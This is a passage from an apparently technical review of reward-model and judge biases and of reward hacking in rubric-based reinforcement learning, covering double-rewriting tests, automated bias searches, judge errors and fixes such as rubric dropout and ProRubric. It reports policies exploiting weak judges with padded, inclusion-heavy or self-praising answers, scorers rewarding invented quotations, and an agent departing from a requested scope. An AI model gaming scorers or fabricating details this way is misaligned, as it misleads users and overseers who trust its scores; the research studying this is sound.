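| Run 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
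| Run 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

All three runs beat the simple average during the search. Afterwards, Runs 1 and 2 still beat it, but Run 3 fell below it, despite having looked better than Run 1 during the search. Run 2 stayed in first place but lost more than half of its advantage.

At least part of this decline came from the pandemic, which fell in the later period, rather than from overfitting. Without 2020, Run 1 did almost exactly as well as it had during the search. Performance on a later holdout set can drop because the earlier result was lucky or because the world changed, and the result alone can't separate the two. With only 36 quarters in the holdout set, even Run 2's lead over the simple average was not statistically significant, and Shin describes the holdout test as a guardrail, not as proof.

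The log helps explain the results. Shin asked the agent to tune one forecasting method without combining it with others. In all three runs, the agent eventually departed from that request when tuning stopped producing gains. In an earlier version of the paper, Shin attributes most of Run 2's lasting improvement to a correction for recent forecast errors, and Run 3's decline to a blend of methods that had produced much of its progress during the search. Researchers could use the log of a rubric search in the same way, to find which criterion was responsible when a rubric fails on new reviews. The log also records how many candidates the agent tried, which is needed to estimate how well the best of that many useless candidates would have scored by chance.

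## Experiments that change one feature of a text at a time

A holdout test can't expose a confounded criterion, because the criterion predicts votes on new reviews too. Comparing reviews of the same age helps only if someone suspected that age was a confounder and recorded it.

A counterfactual pair can test the effect of one feature without a list of possible confounders. Suppose a site pads a review without adding information and shows each reader either the original or the padded copy, chosen at random. Both copies have the same author, product and posting date. If the padded copy does better across enough readers, the padding caused the difference.

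Readers cast the existing votes on the original text, so every pair of original and edited versions needs new scores. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs roughly 1,500 readers per version to distinguish a review that 40% of readers find helpful from one that 45% do. A judge or a reward model can score both versions in seconds, so most published experiments test these automatic scorers.

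### Why researchers rewrite a text twice

The simplest way to check whether a scorer responds to a feature is to compare its average scores for texts with and without the feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that this can mislead even with unlimited data. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos, a scorer that dislikes only typos will seem to dislike negativity. The quantity they want is the average effect of changing the feature and nothing else:

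$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(Y(1)) - R(Y(0))\right]$$

Here $R$ is the score, and $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the same text with and without the feature. Only one of the two exists in the data, so a language model has to write the other. Language models tend to clean up other features of the text as they rewrite it.

To show the problem, Reber and colleagues scrambled the spelling of film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. A reward model gave one of the scrambled reviews, which began "It wsa great", a score of −7.6. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite it to begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would make it seem that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

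The solution was to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that it began with a vowel again. The spelling remained correct and the score remained −5.6, so the difference between the two rewrites was zero, as it should be. Across the dataset, adding more typos pushed the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate hardly changed. Reber and colleagues also tested leading reward models of the time and found much larger effects for length with simple comparisons of labelled texts than with double rewriting. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons.

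The proof that double rewriting works assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and that they affect the score independently of the feature. Typo correction meets the first condition, but the side effects of changing length probably don't. Lengthening a text tends to add examples and shortening it tends to delete them, so these effects don't cancel out. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate component to absorb whatever its rewrites have in common, so it also catches only shared changes.

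### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare automatic scorers with people. For each of five features, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, then rewrote it again to have less. Three people compared the two rewrites for each question. The scorers were four reward models trained on the same preference data and three commercial language models acting as judges.

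The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons on average. They preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The language-model judges chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time. The reward models preferred the answer with more structure, such as lists, 89.5% of the time, but people usually did too, and the two disagreed on only about one pair in eight.

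The jargon results are the closest thing in this literature to a confounded criterion caught in the act. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. A criterion search on that data could have kept jargon as a mild sign of quality. But when jargon was the feature that the researchers deliberately varied, people mostly disliked it. In ordinary answers, jargon may accompany expertise or detail, and people may put up with the jargon to get them. (The comparison isn't perfect, since the two datasets have different questions and raters, and the rewrites laid the jargon on thickly.)

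Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original preference. This could teach the models that adding the feature doesn't make a worse answer the better one. Retraining on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, with some ordinary examples mixed in for the list and jargon features, cut average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, barely changed.

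| Feature | Instruction for the altered answer | Change in disagreement with people, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make it longer and change nothing else | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | Make it more structured | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | Use technical terms for an expert audience | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Flattery | Agree with the user and mirror their language | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
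| Vagueness | Touch on more aspects in less detail | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Retraining clearly helped only with jargon and vagueness. For structure, it may even have done harm, which makes sense because people liked lists as much as the models did. Training a scorer to ignore a feature that is assumed to be superficial can make the scorer worse, so it is worth asking people first whether they value the feature.

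The paper's examples also show how hard it is to change one feature at a time. The sample "longer" answer about exercise adds jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and the word "cortisol", so it has more information and jargon as well as more words. In the main example of vagueness, the specific answer is in prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points. A reward model that favors lists could score the vague answer higher for its format alone.

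### Length bias can run in either direction

Questions with known answers avoid the need for human raters. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems, each with a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length, and a padded version of the correct one. The correct and incorrect solutions both averaged under 200 words, and the padded version averaged 477. A reward model unaffected by padding should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct one is padded.

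None of the five reward models passed. An older one did no better than chance with the unpadded solutions but usually preferred the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose a shorter incorrect solution more often than a padded correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

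Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, which lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing a single direction from a model's internal representation of the text reduced the length and uncertainty biases but did not fix the flattery bias.

The effect of length depends on the scorer, so a general warning that scorers give long texts higher scores is too crude to be a useful check. The effect has to be measured for the scorer in use.

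### Turning the search loop on a scorer

The experiments above test features that the researchers already suspected. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to search for new ones. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They counted a feature $A$ as a bias if adding it raised the reward on average, $R(A) > 0$, but a separate judge preferred the version with the feature less than half the time, $J(A) < 0.5$. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, as a substitute for human opinion.

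The search starts from 20 handwritten topics, such as requests for opinions on politicians. For each topic, a language model writes user prompts, six open models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model receives several answers to one prompt with their scores reversed, so the best-rewarded answer appears worst. It then lists features that are more common in the "low-scoring" answers. The reversal steers it towards features that sound like flaws but that the reward model rewards.

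After merging duplicates, the system tests each candidate by having GPT-5 mini add the feature to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. It keeps the candidates that best combine a high reward with a low rating from the judge, asks a language model for four variations on each, and tests again. Five rounds cover about 320 candidates per topic. The system then tests the remaining candidates on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies and correcting for the number of candidates. Finally, the researchers removed duplicates and kept only the features that seemed undesirable to them.

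Seventeen candidate biases remained, from seven of the 20 topics. Ten of these replicated for both the reward model and the judge on another test set that the search had never used.

The strangest bias was a preference for three spaces between words. After one sampled answer happened to contain a typo, the language model proposed the criterion "contains minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward. It then tried doubled words, which lowered the reward further, and extra spaces, which raised it. The search settled on triple spaces. In the final test on political questions, triple spacing raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriting model, and the judge preferred it only 2% of the time. The average effect was positive in 13 of the 20 topics, but it was −3.7 for workplace emails. A search limited to political questions would have found a real bias but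 been badly misleading about its scope.

The effect of lists also depended on context. Lists did not measurably change the reward across a broad mix of prompts, but they raised it by 2.3 points when users asked for how-to guides.

The reward model also gave higher scores to invented evidence. When users asked about made-up events, adding an unsourced quotation from a named official or organisation raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points. One answer originally stated only that it couldn't verify a change to a video game, and the rewritten version attributed a denial to the game's developer. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader description themselves, covering any specific and subtly false detail, and found an effect of 2.5 points, so the search had found a special case of a wider problem. Similarly, the wording of a rubric criterion may be narrower than whatever makes the criterion work.

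Some of the other biases may be a single bias, in which the reward model scores a refusal higher when any text follows it. Many of the original answers printed in the paper are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding a suggestion to see a mental health professional, or a list of mistakes that get people caught, makes a refusal several times longer. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would have been a good control.

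### Planted biases and the value of repeated rounds

To see what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues deliberately biased the reward. They added a bonus for answers that opened with a word like "Sure", contained section headings or contained lists, and then added random noise. They ran ten trials per setting and tested only the first step, in which the language model proposes features.

The model often proposed the planted feature even when noise almost hid the bonus. As Wang and colleagues note, this suggests that the model didn't rely only on differences between high and low scorers. It probably also drew on what it already knew about common features of chatbot answers. An agent that compares popular and unpopular reviews may also use prior knowledge. That would give it some protection against chance patterns, but it would also make its proposals weak evidence about the data.

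The success rate also depended on how common the feature was, and was highest when a good share of the answers had the feature and a good share didn't. A model can't detect a feature that is missing from every sample, so rare biases such as triple spacing can be found only through later variations.

Wang and colleagues compared three searches that each used 320 candidates: five rounds with four variations per survivor, three rounds with eight, and a single batch. The five-round search found the strongest and most varied biases, and the single-batch search did worst. However, they ran each search only once, only six topics produced results, and they say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

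### A search can overfit to its own rewriter

Seven of the 17 biases failed the final test, even though they had passed validation on new prompts with a correction for multiple testing. The final test was stricter, so some of the seven may be real but too weak to pass it. The detailed results also suggest a second cause for the failures.

During the search, GPT-5 mini did all the rewriting. One candidate, long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas, raised the reward by 6.4 points in the final test when GPT-5 mini added it, but by only 0.3 and 1.0 when the other two models did. GPT-5 mini gave the largest effect of the three for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. GPT-5 mini may just edit more boldly, but a search that keeps candidates because they score well in one model's rewrites will tend to keep that model's side effects too. Testing on new prompts won't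 reveal this if the same model does the rewriting.

Using several rewriting models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but not of habits the models share, such as correcting typos. Wang and colleagues mostly compared the original answer with a single rewrite, because the original rarely had the feature, so their results lack the protection of double rewriting.

### Using right answers to test judges

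Wang and colleagues define a bias using a second language model's opinion, whereas *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses objective correctness. It searches for biases in judges that choose between a right and a wrong answer. A "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer to include a suspected bias, such as novelty, while trying to keep it wrong. If the judge then makes more mistakes across the test set, *BiasScope* adds the bias to a library. The teacher finds new candidate biases by reading the judge's explanations of its errors.

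Across seven open models, this produced between 14 and 48 biases per judge and raised the average error rate by 6.9 points. But the rule for accepting a bias is lax. Any increase in errors is enough, without a significance test, so a rewrite with no real effect would be accepted about half the time. The list of 48 came from the smallest judge, which was already wrong 48.6% of the time, close to guessing. The reported error rates are also somewhat too high because they were measured on the same test set used to decide which biases to keep.

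Lai and colleagues checked whether the rewritten answers won just because they were longer. On a second dataset, rewriting raised one judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When they cut the rewritten answers to about their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. For another judge, the rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. They conclude that length is not the key to the increase, but shortening the answers removed more than 85% of it for both judges. Cutting off the end of an answer may also remove the biased material, so this test can't cleanly separate the effect of length from the effect of that material.

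Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases to build a harder benchmark. From 6,200 rewritten examples, they kept the 1,341 that fooled a strong model whichever answer came first. Human checkers then removed 163, about one in eight, because the two answers agreed. Searching for texts that fool a scorer will also turn up texts with faulty labels, so it makes sense to have people check the examples after selection as well as before.

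### Adding a feature and taking it away

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. Given two answers to the same prompt, a language model suggests features that might explain why one got a higher reward. A feature passes only if adding it to the lower-scoring answer raises the reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers it. He, Wu and colleagues then use the results to train a model that makes better suggestions without testing each one.

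When GPT-4o made the suggestions, 35–38% passed both tests. Training raised the pass rate to 38–48%, depending on the models. These figures should worry anyone who relies on a language model to explain why some texts score higher than others, as AutoQual and AutoMetrics do when they generate criteria. Most of the explanations sound reasonable, even though more than half fail. The true share of correct explanations may be even lower, because the tests check only the direction of the change. If rewrites moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter would still pass both tests.

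Removing a feature cleanly is harder than adding one. When GPT-5 mini was given direct instructions, a judge gave its rewrites an average quality score of 9.4 out of 10 for adding a feature and 8.0 for removing one. He et al. raised the average for removals to 9.3 by first finding the exact words that express the feature and telling the rewriter to edit those.

An edit meant to change one feature of a text can also change others. One example tests whether the reward model gives higher rewards to answers that respond directly before giving context. The prompt is "Why can cattle fly?", and the original answer contradicts itself about whether cattle have wings. The edit adds "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rises by 2.7 points. The added sentence makes the answer more direct, but it also clears up the confusion in the original.

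He et al. retrained three reward models on examples that targeted the features they had found. For one model, accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking (high-scoring answers that aren't better) rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. As a control, they retrained it on an equal amount of ordinary preference data instead, which raised accuracy to 76.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from having more data, and targeting the features added only 2.5 percentage points.

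### From what a scorer rewards to what readers value

Some of these tests would be pointless for a review rubric. If the rubric gives length a positive weight, padding raises the score by definition. Testing the criteria that a judge scores is more useful. If padding a review raises its score for "detail specificity", the judge is partly measuring length, and the rubric counts length twice. AutoMetrics' tests with damaged and reworded texts would not have detected this.

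Even a perfect test of a scorer shows only what the scorer rewards. Finding out whether padding makes a review better or worse requires new judgements from people who see one version or the other. Votes would be a poor choice because a site would have to publish altered reviews under real customers' names, but paid readers could judge the reviews instead. Showing them both versions side by side is cheaper, because about 200 choices are enough to detect a 60–40 preference. It also makes the altered feature more noticeable than it would be on a product page, which Bharadwaj and colleagues raise as a possible problem with their own results.

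Readers can be wrong too. The people in that study chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and none of them could tell from a review whether the coat had survived ten washes. A rewriting model can add "still looks new after ten washes" to any review, and readers will probably like it, which would show that the claim is persuasive. The criterion is useful in existing reviews because most people who write such a sentence have washed the coat, but a model can add the sentence whether or not anyone has.

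A criterion such as jargon can therefore fail a counterfactual test and still be useful for ranking existing reviews. The test matters most when the site plans to publish the rubric as writing advice or train a model on it.

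## Experiments in which the rubric becomes the training target

A site could train a language model on its review rubric, perhaps to turn customers' rough notes into finished reviews. The usual method is *reinforcement learning*. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores each against the rubric, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle repeats, often for hundreds of steps.

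In most of the published experiments, each prompt has its own rubric and the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge decides that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not. Its weight $w_k$ is negative if the criterion describes something an answer should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

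$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer's reward is the total weight of the desirable criteria it meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the weight of all the criteria. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the average reward of all the answers to the same prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. A criterion that every answer meets therefore has no effect on the policy, while one that only a few meet can make the policy more likely to produce answers like those few.

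People or language models wrote most of these rubrics for individual prompts, and nobody selected the criteria for how well they predict a target score, so we can only infer how the results apply to searched rubrics. A searched rubric could well do worse, because it may contain confounded criteria. It also applies the same few criteria to every text, so a trick that works on one prompt works on all of them. One advantage of a searched rubric is that the search has compared its criteria with some human reaction.

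### Credit that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. They ran each training twice, changing only the judge. They compared both judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models that took no part in the training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of the criteria in both fields.

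Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't at the previous check. They calculated what share of these new credits, by weight, all three stronger models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better with the weak judge in medicine, where their share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

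Some of these rejected credits are noise. The policy's answers vary from one check to the next, so an error-prone judge will credit some criteria for the first time even if the policy has learned nothing. The rise in rejected credits is therefore better evidence of exploitation than their starting level. As they rose, the training reward from the weak judge kept climbing while the stronger models' score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached a higher score and kept it.

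The two judges differed much less in an ordinary accuracy test. On answers graded by medical and science experts, the strong judge scored about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement, which matched the three stronger models. The weak judge scored 76 and 75. A site that tested both judges on existing reviews might reasonably choose the cheaper one, and the difference would matter only once training started pushing a policy toward the judge's mistakes.

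Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study such mistakes by planting known biases in a judge. Because they know each bias, they can tell when exploitation starts by seeing when the reward departs from the unbiased score. They also compare how easily a policy discovers each bias with how much it can gain from exploiting that bias.

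### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model describe why the judge went wrong in each of 53,447 rejected credits, and another sort the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common (the examples from reviews are invented):

- *Partial compound* (36%): the criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. A review that mentions washing gets credit for "describes washing and any shrinkage".
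- *Implicit as explicit* (35%): the judge fills in something the text never states. "I wore it all January" gets credit for "states that the coat is warm".
- *Imprecise verification* (29%): the judge accepts a related statement in place of the specific one. Any remark about fit gets credit for "gives sizing advice for tall buyers".

The judges already had instructions to require every part of a criterion, except examples after words like "such as". Splitting compound criteria would fix the first kind of error more reliably. The other two kinds require wording that specifies what the text must state.

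The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have found more errors of the same types over time rather than new types.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three strong models at every check is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts, and measured how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

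$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write unprompted what it would write if it could see the rubric.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the stronger models' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. Using the gap to make that decision had a modest practical benefit. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the stronger models' score was 0.45–1.81% below its best when training stopped at the reward's peak, and at most 0.13% below when it stopped at the gap's peak.

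With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained model in the same test scored 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science, higher than the trained policy ever scored without the rubric. A review site that applies the same ten criteria to every text can therefore put them in the instructions and skip the training. A chatbot can't do this for a new question that has no rubric yet.

The gap only measures how the policy differs from a version of itself that is following the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubric didn't measure.

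### When the rubric leaves something out

In the medical run with the strong judge, the three stronger models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when judging without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Using the strong judge instead of the weak one cut the loss in overall quality by more than half in medicine and by about four fifths in science, but did not eliminate it.

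Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that reward being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more false claims.

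When the researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, false claims rose along with the rubric score. Across all prompts, answers that met more criteria didn't contain more false claims, because hard prompts lead to both fewer met criteria and more false claims.

The 78.4% figure may depend on how the researchers worded the judging instructions. They told models judging without the rubric to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it also singles out the trained policy's main weakness.

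*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a partial check with other models. Without a rubric, its two judges preferred the untrained medical model in 66% and 94% of pairs, so the direction of the result holds. In science, however, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a language model evidently isn't a neutral measure of quality even without a rubric.

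Searched rubrics probably have the same bias towards inclusion. At least seven of AutoQual's ten clothing criteria measure whether a review contains something, such as comparisons or washing results. A search also can't learn to penalise a fault that no existing review has.

### An agent that improved on discovered criteria

*AutoMetrics* reports a better outcome. Its experiment is the only one of these that optimises a system on criteria chosen to predict a target score. The system was an airline customer-service agent in τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers and outcomes a program can check. Ryan and colleagues divided the 50 tasks equally between training and testing. They ran the agent eight times on each training task and used its successes and failures as the target score.

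The search chose five criteria and dropped two because their weights were negative. The remaining three measured whether the agent applied membership benefits correctly, transferred customers to a human when appropriate, and followed the airline's rules. A prompt optimiser then used 2,000 trial runs to rewrite the agent's instructions to raise its score on these criteria.

On the 25 test tasks, the agent's success rate was 0.72 ± 0.06 after optimising on the discovered rubric, 0.68 ± 0.11 after optimising on the true reward, and 0.60 without optimisation. These rates correspond to averages of 18, 17 and 15 successes, so the rubric and the true reward differ by only one task. The improvement over the original agent is still evidence in favour of discovered criteria, because the test measured actual success.

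The airline agent's optimisation probably went well partly because it was short. The medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues used about a million answers (five passes over 12,519 prompts, with 16 answers each), 500 times as many as the airline agent's trial runs. Even with the weak judge, the HealthBench score was still rising after about 400,000 answers. An optimiser that can only rewrite instructions is also less able to find odd shortcuts than one that changes the model itself.

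The criteria were also closely tied to the task. An agent that breaks the airline's rules will usually fail, so rewarding compliance rewards a cause of success. The target score measured success directly, without including other factors such as exposure. A rubric fitted to helpful votes lacks both of these advantages.

A test with 25 tasks could also miss moderate damage, and it measured only task success. Ryan and colleagues warn that criteria drawn from so few tasks may reflect quirks of the data, and they recommend that people review them. They also found that criteria work less well when a different language model applies them, so a site that switches to a stronger judge before training should rerun the search with that judge.

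### Dropping criteria at random

If the rubric stays fixed during training, a policy that finds a template that passes for "well organised" can earn credit for it at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the target less predictable by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step. It still scores all answers to the same prompt on the same criteria, so they can be compared fairly.

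On average, this only rescales an answer's advantage over the others, but it adds noise. If $f$ is the share of criteria dropped and $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ is above the group's average, the variance before GRPO's standardisation is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest, as an intuition and not an established mechanism, that training should be slower to reinforce tricks that work on one criterion than broad improvements. Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of ten. Their total leads are equal, but the first has ten times the variance, so training should reinforce it more slowly.

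Researchers trained policies of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade answers to other benchmarks. For the largest policy without dropout, the stronger judge's medical score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

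Dropping half the criteria raised the largest policy's average late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Across policy sizes, the largest gain in medicine was 3 points. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none.

The peak scores barely changed, so dropout mainly slowed the decline. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak of 67.5% would have been much better than continuing with dropout, but that would require running the stronger judge often enough to notice the peak.

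Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria reward the same thing and the dropout rate is 50%, ordinary dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. *Block Dropout* removes similar criteria together, so both are gone half the time, and it beat ordinary dropout at every model size in both subjects. A searched rubric that contains both review length and paragraph count would be an obvious candidate for this approach.

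POW3R, a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, scored 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for the unchanged rubric. This is a little worrying because search agents also favour criteria that separate texts well, but the result comes from a single run.

### Changing how the criteria add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the worse answers to using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward, because an answer that omits the one piece of advice that matters can make up the points on easier criteria. A policy trained this way answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case.

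The paper's alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group counts only if all of its criteria hold:

$$\tilde{s}_{\text{group}} = \prod_{i \in \text{group}} q_i$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. A group that counts earns the combined weight of its criteria. If the verdicts are independent, meeting one criterion is therefore worth the whole group's weight multiplied by the probability that the others also hold. In a group of five equally weighted criteria, with the other four at 50% each, an easy point is worth 5/16 of what it was in the weighted sum. Each group also has a *failure clause*, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit.

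The table shows results for a small medical policy. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the training didn't use, and coverage is the score on the kind of criteria it did use.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
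| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone doesn't explain it. Grouping the criteria recovered about a third without changing their wording. But ProRubric's policy was still far less appropriate than the untrained model, so missing penalties, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues prefer, could still explain much of the rest. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score is much simpler than ProRubric and worked as well in medicine, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

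Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The difference seems to depend partly on whether an answer can earn credit by mentioning a relevant item without discussing it. In medicine, adding such a mention raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. In writing, adding a mention produced no detectable gain.

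Reviews are a kind of writing, but the criterion "mentions performance after washing" looks more like a medical one. A rubric fitted by linear regression is also always a weighted sum. If a site wanted to group its criteria, it would have to refit the rubric to the votes, because the old weights would no longer apply.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Unlike the remedies above, which change the scoring, *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix the rubric first. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. For example, if the rubric for a question about France's capital only checks for "Paris", an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. A separate judge must confirm that the defect is serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least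 one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the strongest alternative method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. The number of criteria hardly grew. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

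The researchers then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 user queries. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since they didn't follow a long training run to see whether quality peaked and fell. The method needs many model calls per rubric, which requires a lot of computation when every prompt has its own rubric. A site with one rubric would only have to run the method once.

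*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower weakness. In each of its 169 tasks, the supplied evidence can't support the requested conclusion, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. In one task, the evidence includes no trials of whether ivermectin prevents COVID-19 infection, but the requested answer is an exact probability. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An attacker's answer with that figure scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

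Qin and colleagues count a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Across eleven language models, 8–26% of rubrics were exploited on the 150 tasks in the main comparison, and 36–98% on 45 especially difficult tasks. Rubrics based on a written statement of what the evidence does and doesn't support were never exploited on those 45 tasks, but the checking model used the same statements, so the test favoured these rubrics.

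Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. On the difficult tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 36% to 22% for one model, from 42% to 36% for another and from 67% to 49% for a third. The figures depend heavily on which model is used to check answers for dishonesty. With the same rubrics and attacks, three checking models gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. All three flagged 15 attacks in common, so the problem is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

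A policy trained to write reviews could face the same choice. If a customer's notes describe a coat bought yesterday, the policy can write that the coat hasn't been washed and lose the rubric's credit for describing how it washes, or it can make up a washing result.

### Adding criteria during training

Some faults appear only after training has begun. Earlier researchers had noticed policies praising their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled the judge. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria as such habits emerge. For each prompt, a language model compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, merges duplicates, and adds about eight new criteria before the next update.

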